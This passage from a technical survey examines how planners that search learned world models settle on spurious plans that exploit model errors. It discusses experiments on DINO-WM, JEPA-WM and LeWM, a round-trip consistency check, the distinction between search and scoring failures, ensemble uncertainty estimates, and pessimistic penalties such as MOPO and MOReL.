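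Like Smith and Winkler's correction, this approach needs the right probabilities. If only 40% of such doors are open, the route is worth 4 on average, and running the same calculation again would not reveal the mistake.

### Information that the score ignores

The logs contain much more information than the planner's score, which is a single number. Suppose the camera sometimes recorded people walking through the door, but the engineers trained the model to predict only the robot's own position. The model could then be the same in both worlds even though the logs differ. A program that searched the recordings for people near the door might label the plan quite reliably.

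Training turns the logs into a model, and the planner turns the model's predictions into a score. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so the total variation distance between the two worlds cannot increase from the logs to the model or from the model to the score. Even if the score fails to separate genuine plans from spurious ones, the model's predictions or the logs may still contain enough information to do so. Some consistency checks exploit this by using parts of the predictions that the score leaves out.

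Many methods cut each recorded run into single steps and shuffle them, which can also lose important information. Che describes a case where the data cover everything that any policy could reach, and the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features. Some tasks of this kind need an impractical amount of data when the single steps are drawn from an arbitrary mixture of states, but only a polynomial amount when the data are complete runs. Complete runs contain only states that the robot could have reached, and they let a learner add up real rewards over several steps instead of relying on its own estimate of what comes next.

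Neither approach helps with the original door. If no camera ever recorded the door, a person walking through it, or anything else that depends on the lock, then the logs contain no information about the lock that the model could have missed. Complete runs would also be the same whether the door was locked or unlocked.

### Physical laws and other assumptions

Some spurious plans can be rejected without a trial. For example, the plan that sent a ball into a cup through the bottom breaks the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. A program with this rule could reject the plan at once. The two-world argument does not apply here, because the plan would not work in any possible world.

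A rule about how solid objects behave is still evidence from outside the model, because people learned it by observing objects and a programmer then wrote it into the planner. Such rules are also better at rejecting plans than at confirming them. An open door and a locked door are both physically possible, so a route through the door passes the check even if the door is locked.

More specific assumptions can allow more to be inferred from the same data. If a single switch locks every door in the building, a recording of any one door shows whether all of them were locked at that moment. Neural networks also depend on assumptions, though usually less explicit ones, when they make predictions about situations missing from their training data. A network trained on 200 open doors may well predict that the next one is open, and it will often be right. The prediction's reliability depends on how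 closely the new door resembles the old ones, which the network's output may not show.

Even a correct assumption may help very little. In Wang, Foster and Kakade's construction, the features connect the special states to the recorded ones exactly, so unlimited data would be enough to identify the right world. But the connection magnifies errors so much that no realistic amount of data is enough for long tasks.

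### Exact models

The rules of chess fully determine what each move does, so a program that contains them has an exact model of the game. If its search finds a checkmate that works against every possible reply, the rules alone guarantee that it works in a real game. AlphaGo likewise searched with the exact rules of Go, so its 37th move could not have rested on a mistake about what the rules allow.

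Chess programs can still be wrong about who is winning, because they usually can't search to the end of the game and have to estimate the value of the positions they reach. When two programs play each other, each may rate its own position as better, and at least one of them must be wrong. A deeper search can improve these estimates because the rules of chess determine the right answer. The robot's logs don't determine whether the door is locked, so searching deeper can't settle that question.

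The model is also exact only for the game itself. A plan that relies on a particular opponent falling for a trap needs a model of that opponent, which can be wrong in the same way as the robot's model of the door.

### The precise form of the claim

These cases show that a planner can sometimes tell model errors from real opportunities, but it can do so reliably only when its evidence distinguishes them. That evidence consists of the recordings, the model, and any laws or probabilities that its designers built in. Suppose that two environments are both possible given this evidence and would have produced the recordings with nearly the same probability, but the plan works in only one of them. Then no computation can label the plan reliably, because its error rates in the two environments must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of recordings that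 the environments produce. Computation can make better use of the evidence the planner already has, sometimes much better use, but it cannot create new evidence.

The same reasoning applies to any proposed check on a plan. If the check would be no more likely to give a different result with the door locked than with it open, it provides no evidence about the door.

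## Spurious plans measured on released world models

The door example shows that a planner can settle on a spurious plan without any sign of it in the model. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens in three world models that other researchers had trained and released: DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM (from *LeWorldModel*). All three predict latent states from camera images.

### Running the plan after every iteration

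After each of CEM's 30 iterations, Tian and colleagues took the plan CEM would have returned if it had stopped there, and ran all 30 plans in the simulator from the same starting state. This showed whether further search made the plan better or worse.

Their main experiments covered three tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom an agent has to travel between two rooms through a door, and in Cube a robot arm has to move a cube. Wall had 148 problems, each with its own start and goal, and the other two tasks had 200 each.

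On Wall with DINO-WM, the plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 iterations but only 39% after 30. A search of 60 iterations solved only 28%. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with LeWM, where success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

The search solved many problems and then lost them, which these averages don't show. For 122 of the Wall problems, at least one of the 30 plans reached the goal, but the final plan failed on 64 of those. The paper calls this share, 52% here, the planner's *adversarial rate*. The rate can overstate the loss, because a plan that changes from one iteration to the next may reach the goal once by luck. The best single iteration solved about 83 problems and the last one 58, so stopping every search at the best iteration would have gained only about 25 problems.

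On 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems, the researchers could compare the predicted cost of an earlier, successful plan with that of the final, failing plan. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time. CEM had therefore minimised the predicted cost, but the prediction was wrong.

They also ran 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall to see how much of the predicted ranking reflected true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the predicted cost difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. This is probably because the candidates become more alike as the search narrows, so the model's errors account for more of the ranking.

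Some of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range in the data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on Cube from 64% to 61% and on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%. Without this limit, only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were outside the range. The failing plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

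### Thirteen planners

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control) instead of CEM. MPPI also samples action sequences in rounds, but it gives better sequences more weight, whereas CEM weights all the elites equally.

In seven of the thirteen combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. These seven include both planners and all three models. In the other six, the final plan failed on at most 8% of such problems, and in two of those six it failed on none. A model can be safe to search on one task but not on another. With CEM, DINO-WM had an adversarial rate of 52% on Wall but 0% on PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

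Lower prediction error did not guarantee fewer spurious plans. On TwoRoom, recomputing some averages stored inside LeWM cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. That increase is small enough to be chance, but if average error determined the adversarial rate, cutting the error by more than four fifths should have clearly lowered it.

### Scores that might reveal a spurious plan

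A score computed from the model's predictions might still distinguish spurious plans from genuine ones. The researchers compared such scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen spurious plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

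On problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, some of its plans from later iterations still worked and others had become spurious.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Even the best of these, with an AUROC of 0.63, is of little practical use. If the scores of spurious and genuine plans follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that rejects 10% of the genuine plans catches only about 21% of the spurious ones.

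The second row measures how unfamiliar the predicted outcome is. This measure fails because the predicted outcomes look normal. On Cube, 95% of the spurious plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame would be, and on Wall all but one did. CEM selects plans whose predicted end state resembles a picture of the goal, so that state looks ordinary whether or not the plan works.

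Two scores computed from the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, with AUROCs of 0.61 for the size of the largest action and 0.63 for the share of actions outside the training range. Neither exceeded 0.56 on Cube.

The experiment by Tian and colleagues supports the claim that the scores they tried cannot identify these plans, but not their broader conclusion that the model cannot identify them. Their remedy shows that the training data contained useful evidence that these scores did not use.

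### The cause of the failures on Wall

The Wall recordings store the agent's position as numbers alongside the camera frames. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the frames but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same contradiction. The model therefore predicts that an action changes the agent's position by half as much as it really does. CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large, which reached the goal in the model but not in the simulator.

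To confirm the cause, the researchers used the simulator to correct the stored positions and trained the released model a little further on the corrected data. CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. On a subset of 50 problems, the same training gave 42% success with the original positions and 84% with the corrected ones, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

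In another version they read the correct positions off the frames, and success rose to 85%. That correction needed no new trials, so the recordings already contained the information needed to prevent most of these spurious plans. But the recordings alone show only that the frames and the positions disagree, and they needed the simulator results to tell that the frames were right.

The 52% adversarial rate is therefore partly due to one faulty dataset. The faulty positions do not explain the results for LeWM, which lost 16% of its solved problems on Cube with CEM and 47% on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target.

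### The round-trip check

Unlike an image made to fool a classifier, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted result. Tian and colleagues use these actions in what they call the *round-trip check*. The world model predicts states from actions, and a second, small network infers the actions from the predicted states. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the plan is inconsistent with its predicted future.

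The check works in four steps.

1. Take pairs of consecutive encoded frames from the world model's training data, with the actions that the agent took between them.
2. Train the small network to work out the actions from the two frames.
3. During planning, apply this network to the predicted states of every candidate plan, and measure the average squared difference between the actions it reads back and the planned ones. Call this mismatch r.
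4. Add a penalty for r to the predicted cost, so that the planner ranks candidates by

predicted cost + β × (spread of predicted costs / spread of r) × r.

The spreads are standard deviations over the candidates in the current iteration. With β = 1, a mismatch one standard deviation higher penalizes a candidate as much as a predicted cost one standard deviation higher.

The penalty can help even if it does not reliably identify spurious plans. Suppose a spurious plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a genuine one has 0.5. The planner will switch to the genuine plan if the spurious plan's penalty exceeds the genuine plan's by more than 0.3. If both plans fit their predictions equally well, the penalty does not change the planner's choice.

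The three world models predict one state for every five actions, which complicates the second step. An agent that moves three units right and then one unit left ends in the same place as one that moves left first, so the two frames show the sum of the actions but not their order. The network therefore predicts only the sum. On TwoRoom it explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network that predicted each action separately did no better than guessing the average. An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions. With that target, the check reached 64% success on Wall, compared with 76% using the sum.

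| Method on Wall with DINO-WM | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 |
| CEM with actions limited to the training range | 0.52 |
| CEM stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 |
| CEM with an ensemble penalty | 0.61 |
| CEM with a check on individual actions | 0.64 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 |
| CEM with positions corrected in the simulator | 0.82 |
| CEM with positions read from the frames | 0.85 |

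The ensemble penalty lowers the rank of plans on which five versions of the model disagree. All five learned from the same faulty positions, which may be why their disagreement revealed less than the round-trip check did. The check also takes little compute. Its small network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it slowed planning by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

The check helps much less when the agent can replan. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again. Under this procedure, CEM succeeded by its second plan 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

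### What the check needs from outside the model

The round-trip check counts against the strongest version of the claim that a planner cannot tell model errors from real opportunities. The check's small network learns from the same recordings as the world model, and its only inputs are states the world model has predicted. Yet the check cut CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10%. The planner's cost compares only the end of the imagined rollout with the goal, so it missed evidence in the intermediate states.

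This does not contradict the two-world argument, which concerns plans that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The delivery robot's model predicts smooth forward motion through the locked door, so a network that infers actions from the predicted states will recover "forward", as planned. The plan therefore passes the check in both worlds. The check detects predictions that do not match the planned actions, but it misses those that match the actions and are wrong about the building.

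The check can also be less effective when the planner searches for longer. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. That is still far above the 28% for CEM alone, but the drop suggests that a longer search also finds spurious plans with a small mismatch. On Cube and TwoRoom, doubling the search had little effect on success with the check.

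The researchers also used real trials to choose β from four values, running plans on about 50 separate problems for each task. That choice mattered little on the three main tasks, where changing β from 0.5 to 1 changed the success rate by at most four percentage points. The results for all thirteen combinations show that whether to use the check at all mattered more.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate without the check | Success without the check | Success with the check |
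|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
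| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |

(For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the average of its samples, while the success columns refer to the sampled plan that it normally executes.)

Success rose for all seven planners with high adversarial rates and fell for five of the six with low ones. The largest fall was from 67% to 52%, for JEPA-WM on PushT. A penalty that steers the planner away from spurious plans also steers it away from some good ones, which does more harm than good when spurious plans are rare. Finding out which case applies requires running plans in the environment and counting how many problems the planner no longer solves. All of these trials were run in simulators, where testing plans is easy.

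### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can fail because its model scores plans wrongly or because its search misses a good plan that the model would have scored well. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases using a plan already known to work. It compares that plan's predicted cost with those of the candidates that CEM tried. If the known plan has a lower predicted cost than every candidate, the paper calls the result a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen that plan if it had found it. Otherwise the paper calls it a *scoring failure*, because the model scored at least one candidate at least as well as the plan that works.

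| Task and model | CEM failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

The study's clearest evidence of spurious plans comes from failures on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. When Jia and colleagues applied the planner's cost to the frame the simulator reached, it separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 when they applied it to the model's prediction of that frame. The cost measured the right thing, but the predictions were wrong. Two models trained on recordings of real robots showed the same pattern in a simulated kitchen, where all of their failures were scoring failures.

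The distinction predicts whether more search will help. On PushT, a search with four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost for 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes went from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

In another Metaworld experiment, the researchers retrieved 30 recorded action sequences for each of 168 new tasks. Running the sequence that the model rated best solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Running the average of the 30 sequences, without a world model, solved 127. The average also solved more tasks when only the object had to end up in the right place, so its advantage did not come only from placing the robot's hand more accurately. The average did depend on retrieving sequences that ended with the hand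 in the right position, and without that information it solved only 13 tasks. But each model rated the same 30 sequences that were averaged, so its ratings were a poor guide to which one to run.

The kind of failure also depends on how accurate the model is. The researchers reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor to make it less accurate, and left the PushT tasks and the planner unchanged. The share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

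Tian and colleagues found many spurious plans on Wall, while Jia and colleagues classify most failures there as search failures. These findings are compatible because a single failure can be both. Suppose an early, genuine plan has a predicted cost of 0.5, the final plan has 0.2, and a direct route through the door, which CEM never tried, has 0.1. The final plan is spurious because the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it doesn't. It is also a search failure because CEM missed a route with a lower predicted cost. Both studies describe the same outcome, in which the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

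This also explains why more search, the obvious remedy for a search failure, did not work on Wall. Extra iterations refined the spurious plan instead of finding the direct route. CEM did better when Jia and colleagues improved its starting point by replacing a third of its first 300 candidates with recorded action sequences. Its successes rose from 39 to 59 out of 64.

The studies' results agree on PushT. Tian and colleagues found adversarial rates of at most 8%, and most of the failures that Jia and colleagues examined there were search failures. Jia and colleagues' test requires a plan that already works, which limits its use as a safeguard. It can diagnose a planner on practice problems, but not on a problem that nobody has solved.

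### Goals beyond the planning horizon

A planner can also fail when both the model and the search are good. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot and the objects closest to a target state. It succeeded on 92% of Metaworld episodes when the target was five steps away, but on 41% when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded on 40% at twenty steps, so the model's errors made almost no difference at that distance.

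Being closer to the target after five steps does not always mean that a plan has made progress. A gripper may have to move away from an object's destination to pick the object up, which looks like a step backwards. None of the failed plans in the simulator was spurious in the sense used here, because each did exactly what the simulator had predicted over those five steps. They failed because the score was a bad guide to what to do next.

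Neither a predictor 81 times larger nor training on longer rollouts fixed this, but planning all the way to the goal or using nearer goals helped. With the learned model and a distant goal, replanning with a five-step horizon succeeded in 30% of episodes. Extending the imagined rollout to the goal raised this to 47%, and intermediate goals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

A low success rate is therefore a poor measure of how many plans were spurious. To exclude unreachable goals, Tian and colleagues count only problems that some plan from the same search had already solved, which proves that the goal was within reach. Jia and colleagues shorten the Metaworld tasks, because the standard version puts the goal 100 steps ahead and the planner looks only 6 steps ahead, so no plan could have reached it.

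### Studies that find little exploitation

Some planners optimize against a learned model with little sign of exploiting its errors. In the best-known case, from 2019, Janner and colleagues trained policies with imagined rollouts that started from recorded real states and lasted only a few steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the model's predicted return for a trained policy was highly correlated with the policy's real return. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns.

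They suggest that short rollouts give a policy fewer chances to benefit from the model's mistakes. Their best schedule for Hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. But the method also kept running the current policy in the real environment and retraining the model on the results, so the next batch of real data could expose an error the policy had begun to exploit. The result therefore shows that short rollouts can keep exploitation low when combined with regular real trials, but not that a planner can do without those trials.

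*Dream-MPC* describes a planner that searches very little. A trained policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner improves each with a single gradient step, looking three steps ahead. This takes 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for the MPPI planner in the same experiments. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to reach for a point, the gradient step, which optimizes the actions against the model, raised the score in the environment from 2,362 to 4,348. Removing the method's penalty for uncertainty lowered the score only to 4,239, so the planner did not need that penalty to avoid bad plans.

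This evidence is indirect, because a high real score does not show how much the model overestimated the plan's score. In some of the environments, more gradient steps or a longer horizon made results worse, and the paper says model errors may be the cause. A small search that starts from good behaviour has few chances to find those errors, but it may also find fewer improvements.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared predicted and real returns for planners driving a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards. The planners used a model trained only on existing recordings. Younger found no evidence that a gradient planner started from a sampled plan exploited model errors more than a sampling planner did, even though gradients point towards whatever raises the predicted score. At a ten-step horizon, every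 planner's predicted returns were too high, by between 2.05 and 2.19 on average.

Although the planners overestimated returns by similar amounts, an error of 2 is large, because the average return per episode ranged from roughly 0.4 to 2.6 in most of the experiments. Younger attributes the error to the network that estimates rewards beyond the planning horizon, which was deliberately trained to favour the best outcomes in the data. Even if the error does not change the ranking of plans, it makes the predicted return a bad basis for deciding whether to run one. The comparison also cannot show how much the sampling planners exploited the model, because every planner in it optimizes to some degree.

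The same model's safety predictions were much more informative. The robot soon hit a hazard about once in 2,000 steps after plans that the model rated as safe, compared with about once in 30 after plans that it rated as unsafe. The planners searched for plans with good safety ratings, so exploitation could easily have made those ratings worthless. The ratings may have stayed informative because the recordings contained many collisions as well as safe driving, and each observation included the measured distance to the nearest hazard.

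## Uncertainty estimates and pessimistic planning

Younger's planners could rely on the model's safety ratings, possibly because the recordings included many collisions. A planner that could measure how well the recordings cover each plan could rely on the model for well-covered plans and be cautious with the rest. For the delivery robot's untried door, this measure would let the planner mark the door "untested", which is correct whether or not the door is locked.

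A prediction can be uncertain even when the training data covers the situation well. If an unlocked door sticks at random one time in ten, the model cannot predict whether the next push will open it, however much data it has. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the robot records more pushes, so it is the kind that can point to a model error.

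### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same prediction task. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026), each member is a neural network that learns from its own random resample of the recordings. It predicts the next state and a spread around it, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. Differences between the members' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. After enough recorded pushes on the sticky door, every member should predict a 10% chance of sticking, so the members agree even though the outcome is still random.

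Each network starts training from different random weights. Training moves all the networks' predictions towards the same answer where there are recordings, but elsewhere the predictions can still differ.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, calculate the disagreement among K members as

u = (sum of the members' squared distances from their average prediction) / (K − 1).

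If five members predict that a robot will roll 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 metres towards a doorway, u is 0.005. If two predict that it will stay still and three predict that it will roll 2 metres, u is 1.2. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another measure, the largest distance between any two members' predictions, which would be 0.2 metres in the first case and 2 metres in the second.

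Ensembles can be small. When Liu, Peng and colleagues trained an agent in a driving simulator, an ensemble of five members worked better than one of three, but seven or ten members worked about as well as five. Resampling the data made little difference, because the random starting weights already produced enough variety among the members.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose each ensemble member's error is b + d, where b is the same for every member and d differs between them. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels b, so no measure of disagreement can detect it.

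We can calculate how much this matters for an ensemble that predicts the mean of its five members' predictions. Each member's errors average zero, and its average squared error is 1.

| Correlation between members' errors | Average disagreement u | Average squared error of the ensemble's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the members' errors become more alike, their disagreement falls while the real error rises. At a correlation of 0.9, increasing the ensemble to a hundred members would reduce the squared error only from 0.92 to 0.90.

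Ensemble members can make the same mistake for many reasons. They usually train on the same recordings, so a wrong label can cause the same error in all of them. They also tend to have the same architecture, and in latent world models they often share an encoder. Liu, Peng and colleagues' five small networks all take the world model's latent state as input. If the encoder discarded the red light on a lock, none of the five could use it.

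If a robot has seen 200 open doors and no locked ones, the models in its ensemble may well all predict that the next door is open. Their disagreement would be low in both world A and world B, even though the robot has never tried that door.

Frauenknecht and colleagues combine the members' predictions much as an engineer combines readings from several sensors. They rule out a shared error of this kind by assuming that the ensemble is unbiased where disagreement is low, but low disagreement cannot confirm that assumption.

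### Distance from the training data

A novelty score measures how much a planned step differs from the recordings. One common version represents each state, or state and action, as a list of numbers and measures the distance from the planned step to the closest recorded example. A large distance means the recordings contain nothing similar to that step.

This score misses wrong predictions in familiar states. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, a network trained on 12,000 random moves failed to predict that picking up the key would leave the agent carrying it. The agent had often been near the key, so the states just before the mistake would have scored as familiar. On Wall, where DINO-WM had learned from wrong position labels, a distance score did no better than chance at identifying spurious plans.

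The uncertainty score can also be high where the model is accurate. A model that has learned how far a robot rolls per second may still make accurate predictions in a corridor twice as long as any in its data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that uncertainty estimates were more closely related to the model's error than to distance from the data. Some of the penalties that worked well assigned high certainty to states far from any in the data.

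The results also depend on how the program measures distance. An open door and a locked one may differ by only a few pixels, while a change in lighting alters the whole image. A distance computed over all the pixels would then treat the lighting change as the larger difference, even though it is harmless.

### Boundaries of competence

A planner can set a threshold on any of these estimates and use the model only where the estimate is below it. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop an imagined rollout as soon as the ensemble's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. They also stop it when the uncertainty accumulated over all its steps becomes too large, since many small errors can add up to a large one.

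A bound on how much the model can overrate a policy motivates both limits. The bound grows with the length of the rollout and with the worst mismatch between predicted and true outcomes inside the boundary, measured by total variation distance. Without discounting, a ten-step rollout counts that mismatch 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times, and a twenty-step rollout counts it 210 times. Restricting the model to a region where it is accurate therefore allows longer plans for the same bound. Nobody can measure the true mismatch everywhere, so the method uses ensemble uncertainty instead. This requires an unbiased ensemble and networks flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

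Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small, unstable unicycle robot using this approach learned to race with 11 minutes of real-world data and clearly outperformed a conventional planner. The boundary was one part of their method. They also kept testing the current policy on the real robot and retraining the model on the data it collected.

Liu, Peng and colleagues train their agent on imagined rollouts and use a moving boundary to identify risky states. Uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so they keep a running average and standard deviation of the uncertainty at each imagined step. A state counts as risky if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step. The program discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky.

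This filter removes rollouts that are persistently unusual, but a plan can fail because of a single wrong prediction. If a 16-step rollout passes through a locked door at step 5 and then continues along an ordinary corridor, only one state in 16 may be risky, so the filter would keep the rollout. The threshold also depends on the average uncertainty across rollouts, so if uncertainty rises in all of them, the threshold rises too and fewer states exceed it.

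In the driving simulator, the full method earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the agent it builds on. The filter improved results even without the method's other component, which rewards the agent for exploring uncertain states. The agent drove 28% further than DreamerV3, but its measured crash intensity was 25% higher. Liu, Peng and colleagues report task performance but not how closely disagreement matched the model's real errors, so the results show that the filter is useful but not how accurate the boundary is.

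*MEND* (2026) scores each patch of a predicted scene separately, so an average is less likely to hide one bad patch. It can then push suspicious patches towards states that look valid. This would not help the delivery robot, because an open door and a locked door both look valid.

### Subtracting a penalty

A boundary either accepts a prediction or rejects it. A pessimistic planner can instead keep every plan and lower the scores of uncertain ones:

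pessimistic score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty.

The weight λ sets how cautious the planner is. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning policies from fixed recordings, subtracts the uncertainty penalty at every imagined step, so a plan's total penalty reflects the uncertainty of all its steps. *MOReL* (2020) instead separates known combinations of state and action from unknown ones. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown combination, it moves to a halting state and receives a large negative reward. Both methods aim to stop a policy from earning imaginary rewards in situations the data do not cover.

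Suppose the delivery robot's ensemble does disagree about the door, and the penalty is 5. The route through the door has a predicted value of 10, so its pessimistic score is 5. The training data cover the detour well, so it keeps its score of 6. The robot therefore takes the detour in both worlds, which avoids a loss of 6 in world B and gives up 4 in world A.

The penalty manages the risk without establishing whether the door is open, so choosing its size amounts to guessing. The robot takes the detour if the penalty is above 4 and tries the door if it is below 4. If 40% of such doors are open, taking the detour gains the robot an average of 2 per trip compared with trying the door, but if 70% are open, it loses 1. That loss might still be acceptable if the delivery must not fail.

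Step-by-step penalties can also be large when the uncertainty is irrelevant to the plan. An ensemble's predictions may disagree about the colour of a passing trolley, which penalises a plan that would work. A small disagreement about whether the robot fits through a gap may matter far more. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that these penalties treat each predicted step separately and ignore how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward. Its method treats the dynamics model as uncertain when evaluating a policy.

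Even so, the simple penalty is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from existing recordings.

### The guarantee and its condition

Pessimism comes with a guarantee if the penalties are large enough. Let C be a plan's penalty, and assume that the model's error about every plan is at most C in either direction. Let W be the plan with the highest pessimistic score, and let B be any other plan. Then

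T(W) ≥ P(W) − C(W) ≥ P(B) − C(B) ≥ T(B) − 2C(B).

The left-hand inequality holds because the model overestimates W by at most C(W). The middle one holds because W has the highest pessimistic score. The right-hand one holds because the model underestimates B by at most C(B).

The chosen plan therefore does at least as well as its pessimistic score. It is also worse than any other plan by at most twice the other plan's penalty. If the recordings cover a good plan well, that plan's penalty is small, and the planner is certain to do nearly as well. Searching over more plans does not weaken the guarantee, because the assumption covers every plan, including those with the largest errors.

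*MOPO* proves a result of this type for policies, showing that its learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the estimated uncertainty is small. The proof requires an "admissible" error estimator, one that never underestimates the model's error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL.

The door example shows how demanding this condition is. In world B the model overrates the route by 10, so an admissible penalty must be at least 10. An estimator that uses only the logs gives the same penalty in world A, where the model is exactly right. The penalty of 5 was not admissible, and it worked only because the detour happened to be worth more than 5. If the detour were worth 4, the robot would go to the door on a predicted value of at least 5 and, in world B, get 0.

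With a penalty of 10, the robot is guaranteed to earn at least the detour's 6. For the route in world A, however, the guaranteed minimum is only 10 − 20 = −10, which is too low to be useful. Pessimism therefore protects the value of well-covered plans, but it does not ensure that the robot will find a better plan that nobody has recorded.

In practice, no one has a proven upper bound on a neural network's errors. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO instead used a rule of thumb based on an ensemble, and tried only the largest amount of noise that any member predicted, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Later work, including *Revisiting Design Choices*, compared other estimates. In that paper's imagined rollout of the one-legged Hopper robot, the variance across the ensemble followed the model's true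 error most closely. *Revisiting Design Choices* also found that much longer rollouts with larger penalties usually improved performance. But a penalty can improve average performance while being too small for the one plan that the planner picks.

### Correlation with real error

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports the largest recent test of such signals. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and then computed three signals that don't need a separate ensemble.

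- **Re-encoding mismatch:** Decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- **Instability:** The model refines each prediction in several small steps. Measure how much its estimate of the final result still changes in the later steps.
- **Variation between seeds:** Make the same prediction several times from different random noise and measure the spread.

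They divided each of the three signals by the typical amount of motion in the task, because busy scenes raise them all. Unlike Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, the re-encoding mismatch does not compare the prediction with the planned actions. A clear picture of an open door can remain unchanged after decoding and re-encoding even if the real door is locked.

Hansen and Wang tested the three signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. For each sequence, they compared the signals with the quality of the imagined frames, measured relative to repeating the last real frame. Higher signals went with worse predictions, and the rank correlation was about 0.80 in magnitude for all three.

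They also tested whether the signals could detect a world model that ignores the agent's actions or produces a rollout no better than a frozen picture.

| Signal | AUROC for ignored actions | AUROC for rollouts no better than a frozen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding mismatch | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
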